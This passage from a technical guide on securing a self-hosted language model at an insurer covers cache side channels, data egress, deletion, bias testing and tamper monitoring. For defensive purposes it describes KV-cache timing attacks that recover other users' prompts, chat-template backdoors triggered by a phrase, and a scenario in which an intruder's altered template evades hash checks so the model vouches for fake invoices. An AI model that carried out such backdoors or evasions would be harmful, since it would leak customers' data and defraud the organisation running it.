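*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested published attacks on models of different sizes. One attack identified the next token of another user's prompt in 92.4 per cent of cases on a 14-billion-weight model, but in 6.2 per cent on a 1.8-billion-weight model. Larger models take longer to process a prompt, so the cache saves more time and the difference is easier to measure. Another attack looked for a name and a medical condition, each from a list of 500, and found both 59.4 per cent of the time on the larger model but never on the smaller one.

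These tests ran one request at a time, which is ideal for an attacker. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the timing signal on a live vLLM server with other users. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, the signal scored 0.65 in normal operation and 0.53 to 0.57 under added load. In vLLM's own tests (OSV, 2025), it scored 0.99 once eight tokens matched.

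The insurer's server is often quiet enough for such an attack. It receives 5,000 requests over an eight-hour day, or about one every six seconds, and hardly any in the evening. Its 30-billion-weight model is also larger than any that Yan and Zhang tested.

Giving each user a separate cache reduced the success rate of every attack in the tests to 1 per cent or less. Answers from the 14-billion-weight model then took 44 to 46 per cent longer to begin, which would be a fraction of a second for most of the insurer's staff. In vLLM, the gateway can separate the caches by adding a "salt" to each request, a value that becomes part of the cache's key. The gateway should set a random secret salt for each employee and overwrite any salt the employee's program sends.

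Some gateways also store answers and return them when someone asks a similar question. If the gateway doesn't check who is asking, one employee can see an answer meant for another, even when nobody is attacking the system. The insurer should turn this caching off for questions about customers.

### Local software that sends data out

A model server installed in the insurer's data centre can still send prompts to a model running elsewhere. Ollama's *Cloud models* (2025) introduced models that run on Ollama's service but work with the same commands and tools as local ones. An employee who picks "gpt-oss:120b-cloud" from the list sends the whole prompt, including any retrieved passages, to that service, and only the "-cloud" at the end of the name indicates this.

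Ollama says it doesn't see prompts when a model runs locally, and that it processes cloud prompts without storing them or training on them. A cloud prompt containing a customer's diagnosis still leaves the insurer's network, which may breach the insurer's own rules. An administrator can turn off the cloud functions by setting `disable_ollama_cloud` to `true` in `~/.ollama/server.json`, or by setting the environment variable `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1`, and then restarting Ollama. This also turns off Ollama's web search.

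Web search is a risk in any product, because the model writes the search terms and may include a customer's name and illness. Software libraries may send their makers usage statistics and crash reports, and the crash reports can contain part of a prompt. Hosted logging tools are a greater risk, since developers often set them up to record every prompt and answer in full. A team that adds one to investigate slow responses may send out more customer data than it would by using a cloud model.

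The insurer can find these connections on a test copy of its system with invented customers. An engineer blocks all outgoing traffic, uses every function and reads the firewall log. Each blocked attempt needs an explanation and either a setting that stops it or a documented exception. The outbound rules on the production server block any connection that a later update turns back on.

### Encryption and confidential computing

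Encryption at rest protects data on a disk that is stolen or thrown away. It doesn't stop an intruder on the running server, because the server has already unlocked the disk. The organisation has to encrypt the index, logs and backups as well as the documents, and keep the keys on another machine. Encryption in transit protects data moving between machines. It should cover internal connections to the inference server, the index and the log server, because an infected machine on the same network could otherwise read the traffic.

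The data is still readable in memory while the model works on it. Confidential computing closes part of this gap with a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the area's memory, so that even an administrator of the host machine can't simply read it. A graphics processor can have similar protection. The process that proves which software is running is called attestation:

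1. The processor computes a hash of the software that starts in the protected area.
2. It signs the hash with a key built into the hardware.
3. A separate key server checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved version.
4. If they match, the key server releases the key that unlocks the customer data.

Attestation depends on the signing key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix extracted such keys from fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their attack, TEE.fail, records encrypted memory traffic with a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. Intel and AMD processors encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way each time, so repeated patterns reveal information about the keys. An attacker with a stolen key can pass NVIDIA's attestation for graphics processors while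 running the model without protection.

CyberInsider reports that the equipment for the TEE.fail attack cost less than $1,000. Two attacks published a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on the older DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail also works on DDR5, which the latest protected servers use. At the time, neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attacker also has to compromise the operating system's kernel, and that the attack takes about three minutes. In a large cloud data centre, few people could both reach the hardware and compromise the kernel. At the insurer, a platform engineer may have administrator rights and a key to the server room, so confidential computing gives little protection against that engineer. It is more useful on rented machines in a private cloud, where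 it makes it much harder for the cloud company's administrators to spy remotely. For its own server room, the insurer should first buy locks and a camera, and require two people to be present whenever a server is opened.

### Retention and deletion

Keeping full logs for 30 days instead of a year reduces the number of exchanges a breach could expose from about 1.8 million to 150,000, and leaves the insurer with fewer customers to notify. For longer investigations, the insurer can keep a record of who asked, when, which documents the search returned and which model answered, without the text of the exchange.

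Deletion often leaves data behind. Chakraborttii and colleagues stored 5,000 records in the vector database ChromaDB and deleted 500 with its normal delete command. The database no longer returned them, but all 500 embeddings were still in the index file. An index from FAISS, another common tool, had no delete function. Anyone who can read the disk or an old backup can therefore try to recover text that the insurer has told a customer it erased.

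Suppose a former customer asks the insurer to erase her data, and no law requires it to keep her file. The insurer has to follow the data through every place in the table:

1. Delete the source documents and any chat histories that mention her.
2. Remove her passages from the index and rebuild it. Alternatively, the insurer can encrypt embeddings from the start and destroy the key to hers. This prevented all recovery in Chakraborttii and colleagues' tests, but an ordinary database deletion can leave the key itself on the disk, so the key belongs in protected hardware.
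3. Clear stored answers and restart the inference server, which empties the cache in memory.
4. Let the logs expire after 30 days. If the insurer keeps backups for 90 days, the last copy of a log entry disappears about 120 days after the conversation.
5. Keep a list of deleted document numbers, without names, and apply it again after restoring a backup. Otherwise her file comes back.
6. Check the training records to see whether any fine-tuned model learned from her letters.

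If an insurer trained a model on a customer's letter, it can't find the letter in the weights and delete it, because training spreads the effect of each example across many weights. Unlearning methods try to reverse that effect with further training. Liu and colleagues count unlearning as removal only if tests show that nobody can reconstruct the data, because the model may only have learned to refuse questions about it.

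The reliable way is to fine-tune the original downloaded model again without her letters, and delete the old weights along with their adapters, quantised copies and backups. The insurer then has to repeat the full set of tests on the new model. Retraining for every request would be expensive, so the insurer might collect requests and retrain once a month, if its data protection officer accepts the delay. If it removes personal details before training, as recommended above, it will rarely have to retrain.

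## Testing for unintended bias

A retrained model can pass every security test and still treat some customers worse than others. Bias here means an unintended, systematic difference in treatment or error between groups of people. For example, the insurer's claims-flagging model might send 10 per cent of one group's claims to manual review and 13 per cent of another's. Each flag may look reasonable to its reviewer, so the insurer can find the difference only by comparing many claims.

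### Where bias comes from

| Source | How it could happen at the insurer | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | The model learned from web text that links certain names with fraud. | Test the downloaded model before changing it. |
| Fine-tuning on local records | Reviewers used to check one district more closely, and the model copies them. | Compare the model before and after fine-tuning. |
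| Retrieval | A search for similar cases returns old fraud notes, mostly about one nationality. | Repeat the requests without the retrieved passages. |
| System prompt | An instruction to look for unusual documents counts against foreign invoices. | Repeat the requests with a neutral prompt. |
| Quantisation | Rounding the weights changes answers the model was unsure about. | Compare the full-precision and quantised versions. |

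A developer's published bias test covers only the original training, because the developer tested its own weights with its own prompts. The result may not apply to the next version. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of résumé screening, found that the size and direction of racial bias depended on the model, its training date and the prompt, and that the direction reversed between model generations, so the insurer has to test the exact version it runs.

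### How quantisation changes bias

Four recent studies of how quantisation changes bias use BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about short scenes. In one scene, a boy and a girl stay behind after a maths class, and the model is asked who is bad at maths. The scene doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "unknown", and "the girl" counts as a stereotyped answer. Other versions of the scenes do contain the answer.

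Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, put 12,148 questions without an answer to three models, five times each. They picked out the questions for which the full-precision model never chose the stereotype, then counted how many of these got at least one stereotyped answer after quantisation:

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
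| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

An ordinary quality check could miss the change. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B's perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only 2.8 per cent.

The table leaves out the answers that changed from stereotyped to neutral. Even with these included, the average share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5 to 24.2 per cent at 3 bits.

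Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, ran 13 tests on 50 quantised versions of ten models and counted the answers that changed from biased to unbiased or the reverse. On BBQ and one other test, 13 to 14 per cent of answers changed in this way even where the overall score had not changed significantly. Quantising to 4 bits caused four to six times as many changes as quantising to 8 bits, and larger models were no more stable. In one quantised model, biased answers about short people fell by 14.1 per cent, and in another, those about men rose by 18.6 per cent. But the two tests closest to the insurer's work, which asked models to predict a person's income or whether a borrower would default, showed negligible change in overall bias.

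Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, also found that the effect of quantization on bias depends on the model. With one 4-bit method, Llama-3.1-8B's bias score on BBQ questions without an answer rose from 3.8 to 7.0 out of 100, while Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 2.2 to 1.6, a change that was not statistically significant.

A lower bias score can also mean that the model declines to answer more often. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) compared 50 quantised versions with their originals. Biased answers became less frequent in 26 of them, but 20 of those 26 also chose "unknown" more often even when the scene described contained the answer. The results also depended on the prompt, as only 14 of the 50 versions changed in the same direction under all five wordings of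 the task.

Overall, 8-bit quantisation changes little, but 4-bit quantisation changes individual answers in ways nobody can predict from the model's name or size. The insurer's 30-billion-weight model takes up about 30 gigabytes at 8 bits, compared with 15 at 4 bits. If the hardware allows it, the insurer should use 8 bits for any task that affects how it treats a customer. The claims-flagging model may be a small conventional model that nobody has quantised, in which case its training records are the more likely source of bias.

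### How fine-tuning changes bias

In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion weights on harmless conversations and tested 235 of the resulting versions on a shorter form of BBQ. For questions without an answer, a quarter of the versions lost at least 13 percentage points of accuracy. Results were worst for questions about sexual orientation and nationality. Fine-tuning on programming tasks also reduced accuracy on these questions.

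The damage depended on the starting model and the training method. Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed on average, while a quarter of the Llama versions lost at least 30 points. IA3, which trains only a few scaling factors and leaves the original weights unchanged, caused no significant decline. Methods that train an artificial prompt did the most harm.

*mFARM* (2025) fine-tuned models for two clinical tasks, emergency triage and prescribing opioid painkillers, and found that accuracy rose while fairness stayed about the same or improved slightly. This is encouraging for an operator with a narrow task, but the original models are a weak baseline for fairness. They often gave the same answer to every case, and a model that always answers "yes" treats all groups alike.

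### Slant in answers

Bias can also affect what a model tells people. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government centre that tested GLM-5.2, measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese state narratives. It asked 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as the American models. According to Ticong, 5 per cent of DeepSeek V3.1's English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese answers matched such narratives, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself, so the bias is also present when an operator downloads and runs the model.

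CAISI is a US government body assessing a foreign competitor, and the US Commerce Secretary presented its report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". All the questions concerned China, so the test couldn't show whether American models repeat their own government's positions.

Researchers outside the US government have found a similar slant. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that, when asked about politically sensitive topics concerning other countries, DeepSeek switched to Chinese official messaging in about one in four answers and Kimi in about one in three. Removing a model's refusals may not remove its slant. When the China Media Project tried an "uncensored" version of DeepSeek, the answers still put official messaging first.

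The language of the question makes a large difference. In CAISI's later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. CAISI used a larger set of questions for this test, so these figures aren't comparable with those for DeepSeek.

A model that drafts a health insurer's letters about refused claims might explain the right to appeal to some customers and leave it out for others. To check this, the insurer can have the model draft letters about the same 200 refused claims under different names and in each language its customers use. Reviewers who can't see the names then record whether each letter mentions the right to appeal, the deadline and a contact person.

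### Comparing outcomes across groups

The simplest test of the claims-flagging model compares how often it flags each group. The insurer needs enough claims to tell a real difference from chance. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of claims needed from each group is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so if the groups don't differ, the test raises a false alarm one time in twenty. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 10 and 13 per cent:

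n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

Detecting a smaller difference takes far more data. To detect a difference between rates of 10 and 11.5 per cent, the insurer would need about 6,700 claims per group. Groups are also rarely the same size. If the group with the 13 per cent rate files only a tenth of all claims, the insurer needs about 1,070 claims from that group and 9,650 from the other.

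Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent comparisons at the 5 per cent significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent, even if the model treats every group alike. The insurer should choose its main comparisons in advance and retest any surprising result on new claims.

### How the choice of measure decides the verdict

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. For the same set of the insurer's claims, the ratio of the flag rates is 10/13, or 0.77, which is below the threshold, while the ratio of the rates of not being flagged is 87/90, or 0.97, which is well above it.

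The rule was designed for favourable outcomes such as getting a job. The closer equivalent here is not being flagged, and on that measure the model passes. But flags are rare, so the ratio between the two groups' unflagged rates will nearly always be close to 1. Even if the model flagged 5 per cent of one group's claims and 20 per cent of the other's, the ratio would be 0.84. The insurer should report both flag rates and the difference in percentage points, and decide what difference it will tolerate before it sees the results.

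A further conflict arises when the groups have different base rates, meaning that different shares of their claims need review. Suppose 8 per cent of claims in group A and 12 per cent in group B need review. In both groups, the model flags 79 per cent of the claims that need review and 4 per cent of those that do not.

| Per 1,000 claims | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that need review | 80 | 120 |
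| Correct flags | 63 | 95 |
| Wrong flags | 37 | 35 |
| All flags | 100 | 130 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 63% | 73% |

The model satisfies equalised odds, which requires equal error rates, but not demographic parity, which requires equal flag rates. It also fails predictive parity, which requires flags to be equally reliable in both groups, because its flags are less reliable for group A. The insurer could equalise the flag rates by flagging 30 more claims from group A or 30 fewer from group B, but the error rates would then differ. No model can satisfy all three measures while the base rates differ.

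The insurer has to choose its main measure according to the harm it wants to prevent. A wrong flag delays payment to an honest customer, so the best choice is the rate of wrong flags among valid claims. In this example, that rate is 4 per cent in both groups.

The accuracy of that measure depends on how well the insurer knows which claims needed review. If reviewers used to examine group B more closely, they would have found more problems there, and the 12 per cent may partly reflect their bias. The insurer also never learns what it missed in claims that nobody reviewed. It should have people review a random sample of all claims, without telling them which ones the model flagged or which group the customer belongs to.

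### Changing one detail of the same file

A difference in results between groups isn't enough to identify the cause, because the groups may file different kinds of claims. A paired test, like CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1, rules out that explanation by changing only one detail of the same file.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models for bias on their own server, using 8,373 real mortgage applications from five US states. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Each model assessed every application twice, once with its real neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same.

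Three of the four models rejected applications significantly more often when they had a minority neighbourhood. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap. For applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it rejected 54.7 per cent of the originals and 34.0 per cent of the versions with a white neighbourhood. A version of Llama fine-tuned for finance had a smaller average gap (8.8 percentage points instead of 12.0), but it cited credit history more often when rejecting applications from minority neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no credit history.

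Mistral-7B rejected both versions at nearly the same rate, but its reasons differed. When it rejected both versions of an application from a mostly Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "other" as a reason 51.3 per cent of the time for the original and 7.7 per cent for the altered version. An applicant can't correct or dispute "other", so the insurer should compare the reasons for its flags as well as the number of flags.

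These gaps may be larger than in real lending. The applications lacked credit scores, and the prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority share, so the models had little other information to use. Agarwal and colleagues also used one fixed chat format instead of each model's own template.

The insurer could take 1,000 past claims and create a second copy of each with a different name. Only pairs in which the two results differ provide evidence of bias. Suppose the model flags 40 claims only under the foreign name and 15 only under the other. McNemar's test, which Agarwal and colleagues also used, compares these two numbers:

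(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) ≈ 11.4

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference is 2.5 percentage points. If the rates were 10 and 12.5 per cent, comparing separate groups would take about 2,500 claims per group to detect it with 80 per cent power. The paired test needs fewer because each claim serves as its own comparison. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the insurer should also compare its answers on identical copies of each claim to measure how many differences arise by chance.

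A paired test that changes only the name misses bias linked to other details. If the model treats a postcode or a foreign clinic as suspicious, changing the name won't reveal it, but the flag rates of the two groups will still differ. The insurer therefore needs to run paired tests and compare flag rates between groups.

### Testing without group data

An insurer usually knows its customers' ages but may not be allowed to record their ethnicity or religion. It can still run paired tests for these traits, because the tester invents the detail that differs within each pair. If the customers are invented too, the test needs no real personal data.

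For group comparisons, the insurer can use public statistics about neighbourhoods, as Agarwal and colleagues did. These statistics describe areas rather than individuals, so the measured difference between groups could be smaller than the true one. If the two groups are the same size and the neighbourhood indicates the right group 80 per cent of the time, a true difference of 3 points is measured as 1.8, and the insurer needs about 4,900 claims per group to detect it instead of 1,770.

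Guessing each customer's ethnicity from their name is riskier, because the guess may itself count as sensitive data. A voluntary survey is more accurate if an outside body keeps the answers and gives the insurer only totals, but the people who respond may not be typical. The data protection officer should approve any of these methods before the insurer collects anything. (The section on auditing covers the legal duties.)

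### What the insurer can correct

The simplest correction is to remove details the task doesn't need. The claims-flagging model can do without a customer's name, and probably without the full postcode. A clinic's address can still reveal the customer's district, so the insurer has to repeat the group comparison afterwards.

Telling a language model to be fair is an unreliable way to reduce bias. Agarwal and colleagues tried three such instructions. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood reduced its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but the same instruction slightly increased the gap in Qwen2.5-7B. Telling Llama to act as a fair-lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1 points. The instructions also made "other" a more common reason for rejecting applications from minority neighbourhoods.

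Correcting the training data or the weights has a better record, though it does not guarantee a fair model. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that fine-tuning on the full training data gave significantly fairer results than putting examples in the prompt in 72.2 per cent of comparisons, and that removing bias from the data first helped further. *PRIDE* (2025) significantly reduced bias against queer identities by training a small adapter, but training an artificial prompt had no significant effect. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), a correction reduced the average gap in loan terms between white and Black applicants by about a third, and by up to 70 per cent in the worst cases.

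If the bias comes from past decisions, the insurer should have several people reassess a sample of old claims with names and addresses hidden, then retrain the model on their judgements. If it comes from retrieval or the system prompt, the insurer can remove the old notes or rewrite the instruction without retraining the model. It could also set a different flagging threshold for each group, but treating customers differently because of their group may be unlawful.

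Until a correction has passed both tests, the insurer can limit the harm by reviewing flagged claims within two working days, so that a wrong flag delays an honest customer's claim by no more than that. The insurer can cover the cost of the extra reviewers by raising the flagging threshold for everyone.

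## Monitoring for tampering and responding to an incident

The tests and approvals described so far apply to the model as the insurer installed it, but someone can still change its files or settings later. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents from 2025 in which users of the chatbot Grok on X received answers based on an altered system prompt. The operator blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

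### What to record for each request

After an incident, an investigator has to reconstruct what the model received and what it did. For each request, the insurer should record:

- the user, the time and the conversation number
- the hash of the weights, template and settings, and the version of the system prompt
- the identifiers of the retrieved documents and any claim numbers
- every tool call, with its contents, its result and the person who approved it
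- the question and the answer, in full or in a reduced form.

The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends a similar list and adds configuration changes, such as wider permissions or replaced keys.

An administrator who can change the template could also delete the log entries that record the change. The model server should send each entry immediately to a separate log server, where nobody can edit or delete it until it expires. Someone other than the model server's administrators should run the log server. An intruder can still stop the entries or send false ones, so the log server should raise an alarm if entries stop arriving, and the gateway should keep its own record to compare with the log.

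### How much text to keep

Besides customers' diagnoses, full logs show what each employee asked and how quickly they worked, so a manager could use them to monitor staff.

| Form | What an investigator can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Reconstruct the whole exchange | A leak exposes diagnoses and employees' questions |
| Redacted text | Read the exchange without names and numbers | Redaction misses some details and may remove evidence |
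| Metadata and a hash of the text | See who asked, when, and which documents and tools the model used | Nobody can read an unknown prompt |

The Isle of Man centre suggests the two reduced forms for operators who consider full prompts too sensitive to store. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that someone sent a particular text, but only if the investigator already has that exact text. An outsider could also guess short, predictable questions and compare their hashes with the stored ones, so the insurer should use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

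The best compromise for the insurer is to encrypt the full text, open it only for an approved investigation and delete it after 30 days, as recommended earlier, but keep the metadata for a year. The insurer should also prohibit, in writing, any use of the logs to assess staff performance. Deleting the text after 30 days limits how far back a full investigation can go. If a tampered model goes unnoticed for 40 days, investigators will have only metadata for the first ten.

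### Three checks for tampering

A separate machine should regularly hash the weights, template, tokenizer, adapters, system prompt and filters, and compare the results with the approved values in the vault. For the insurer's model, this takes about a minute. The check must include the command that starts the server, because a start-up option can load a different template and leave the approved file untouched. The check should also query the server for the template in use, since the one in memory may differ from the file on disk.

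Criminals already use templates in this way. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports on five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. Two contained a hidden program for controlling the victim's computer, but their templates didn't try to start it until an update on 26 November. Someone who checked only the first version's template would have found no trigger.

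*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) warns that comparing templates with the publisher's original causes false alarms, because many organisations customise theirs. The insurer avoids this by comparing the running template with its own approved version.

**Comparing the model list with the inventory can reveal tampering.** Any unknown name needs an explanation. The comparison should also include hashes, because an intruder can replace a model and keep its name. As with the open Ollama servers that Rapid7 scanned, an intruder may also have deleted the entries that would reveal the intrusion.

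**Repeating a fixed set of prompts** can reveal problems that a file comparison misses, such as a gateway that forwards requests to the wrong model. Like the tests before deployment, it misses a hidden trigger that none of the prompts contains. Fogel and colleagues altered the templates of 18 models so that a certain phrase added hidden instructions. The models' factual accuracy fell from 90 to 15 per cent on average when the phrase was present, but their answers showed no measurable decline without it.

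### Why identical prompts produce different answers

Most applications let the model choose its next token partly at random. The "temperature" setting controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, but the answers can still vary.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to a 21-digit number and then subtracting that number gives 0, but subtracting the number from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. An inference server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which the graphics processor adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer continues from that token.

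Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending the same prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), this variation is large enough to invalidate benchmark results that ignore it.

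An alarm that required identical text would therefore go off constantly. The insurer can reduce the variation by running its prompts one at a time when the server is quiet and comparing only the start of each answer. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a setting that makes answers independent of the batch, but the setting is still in beta and may slow the server down. In Thinking Machines' own test of such a method, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

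The choice of prompts matters too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation hardly affects tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1, and most affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. Prompts with one obvious answer therefore cause few false alarms. Prompts with two almost equally likely answers are more sensitive to a real change, but the insurer has to run them many times and compare how often each answer appears. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses such prompts and costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only output text.

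### Setting an alarm threshold

The insurer first needs to measure the normal variation. It runs 200 fixed prompts every night for a month on a configuration that it has just verified, and counts the answers that differ in substance from the reference answers. Suppose 3 per cent differ on average:

expected number = 200 × 0.03 = 6

standard deviation = √(200 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 2.4

threshold = 6 + 3 × 2.4 ≈ 13.2

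An alarm set at 14 or more changed answers would go off by chance on about 0.3 per cent of nights, or roughly once a year. The formula assumes that the answers vary independently, but a busy server can affect many of them on the same night. If the month of measurements shows a larger standard deviation than the formula gives, the insurer should use the measured one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining measurements from all the hardware the operator approves, so that a switch to another approved graphics processor doesn't set off the alarm.

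Refusals need their own threshold. If the set includes 50 harmful requests and refusals fall from 48 to 40, only eight answers have changed, which is too few to trigger the general alarm.

Chauvin and colleagues use a more sensitive test. They send the model the letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to its first output token, which vLLM can also report. They compare the averages from two successive 24-hour periods. In experiments, the test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, although small adapters were hard to detect with any of the methods tested.

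They also monitored 189 hosted models every hour and raised an alarm only if a difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. A year of these checks involves about 1.7 million comparisons, so a threshold of three standard deviations would produce more than 2,000 false alarms if the results were normally distributed. Their rule found 37 suspected changes, but no provider confirmed what had happened. The test can't distinguish an attack from a software update, so the first step after an alarm should be to check the list of approved changes.

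### Warning signs

| Sign | Harmless cause | Harmful cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown model name | A colleague's experiment | An outsider has loaded or created a model |
| Heavy load at night | A batch job | Someone is using the model or mining cryptocurrency |
| New outbound connection | An update or usage statistics | Data theft, or a download of malicious software |
| Sudden change in refusals | A new filter or a different kind of work | Altered weights, template or system prompt |
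| Repeated near-identical prompts | A faulty script that keeps retrying | Someone is extracting data or refining an attack |

Monitoring load is important because, as Sysdig points out, attackers who use an exposed local server face no quota and leave no invoice that would reveal the theft. The NSA guidance also names frequent or repetitive inputs as a possible sign of an automated attack.

### The response, in order

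1. **Isolate the server.** The engineer on duty blocks its network connections and turns off the email tool, but leaves the machine running, because switching it off erases the memory. Staff work without the model until further notice.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** The security analysts copy the memory, disk, model list, start-up command and logs, hash the copies, and suspend the automatic deletion of logs. They don't run an unknown model or visit an address in its name.
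3. **Replace credentials.** Using a clean device, they replace every password and key that the server stored or could reach. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe attacks on AI systems in which intruders collected credentials and set up lasting access.
4. **Rebuild from approved files.** The engineers install a fresh operating system, copy the model from the internal store and verify its hashes. They choose the version by its hash and approval record, because a recent backup may contain the alteration. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) calls for tests of performance, safety and compliance before the model returns to service.
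5. **Check connected systems.** The analysts look for unusual access to the document index, email system and claims database. Cornelißen reports that 28 per cent of the open Ollama servers also had embedding models, which suggests that many were connected to a document search.
6. **Notify.** The data protection officer assesses the legal duties from the first hour, while the technical work continues.

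An unfamiliar model on the server shows that someone was able to send commands to the server. The same person may have copied passwords, created another account or rewritten the template of an approved model. Deleting the unfamiliar model undoes none of this, and it destroys evidence of when and how they got in.

### When the 72 hours begin

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation must report a personal data breach to the supervisory authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, which is likely with leaked diagnoses, the organisation must also tell the people affected.

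Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, an organisation is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The notification period starts then, not when the intruder gets in, and an unexplained alarm doesn't necessarily start it. The organisation may investigate briefly, but it can't delay the investigation to gain time. Unauthorised changes to personal data, such as a false entry in a customer's file, can also be a breach.

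The first report can be incomplete, with details to follow. An insurer in the EU may also have to report a major IT incident to its financial supervisor under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which sets a shorter first deadline.

### A template altered nine days earlier

Suppose an intruder has a platform engineer's password and wants the insurer to pay a clinic's fake invoices. They write a template that adds a hidden instruction whenever a request mentions the clinic, telling the model to describe the clinic's invoices as already checked.

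| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 07:00 | The intruder restarts the server with an option that loads the altered template from another folder. |
| The next nine days | The nightly hash check reads only the approved folder and finds nothing. None of the fixed prompts mentions the clinic. |
| Thursday of the following week, 07:00 | A monthly check of the start-up command raises an alarm. |
| 07:20 | The engineer on duty finds no approval for the change and isolates the server. |
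| 08:00 | The analysts copy the evidence and suspend log deletion. |
| 11:00 | They find that the intruder also opened a troubleshooting file with questions about 300 customers. The insurer is now aware of a personal data breach. |
| 14:00 | The analysts finish replacing the credentials. |
| Friday, 16:00 | The rebuilt server passes its tests and returns without the email tool. |
| Saturday, 12:00 | The data protection officer sends the first report. |
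| Sunday, 11:00 | The 72 hours end. |

A cautious insurer would count from the first alarm at 07:00, a difference of only four hours. Checking the start-up command every hour would have limited the exposure to about 600 requests, even at the busiest time of day.

### Which answers, emails and decisions to review

In nine days, the model handled 45,000 requests and the insurer's staff sent 2,800 emails through the tool. The logs can narrow this down, because a template is an ordinary program. An engineer runs each logged conversation through both templates in a sandbox. If the results are identical, the alteration didn't affect what the model received. Suppose they differ for 180 requests:

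| What to review | How to find it | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | The 180 requests, plus later answers in the same conversations | Full text and conversation numbers |
| Emails | Messages that the tool sent from those conversations | Tool calls with recipients, contents and approvers |
| Claim decisions | Claims that those conversations mention and that staff decided afterwards | Claim numbers and the decision history in the claims system |

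If 60 emails came from these conversations, checking them at three minutes each would take three hours. Without the logs, the insurer would have to spend 140 hours checking all 2,800. The insurer could find requests that retrieved the clinic's documents from metadata alone, but not requests in which a handler typed the clinic's name. It could find those in redacted text only if the redaction had kept the name.

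The separate model that flags claims doesn't use the altered template, so its scores are still valid if its own files and settings match the approved record. The insurer should ask the handlers whether they passed on any of the affected answers by phone or copied them into a customer's file. The insurer also has to remove the false statements from the chat histories, or the chat model will receive them again when someone resumes an old conversation.

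## Auditing the model inside the organisation

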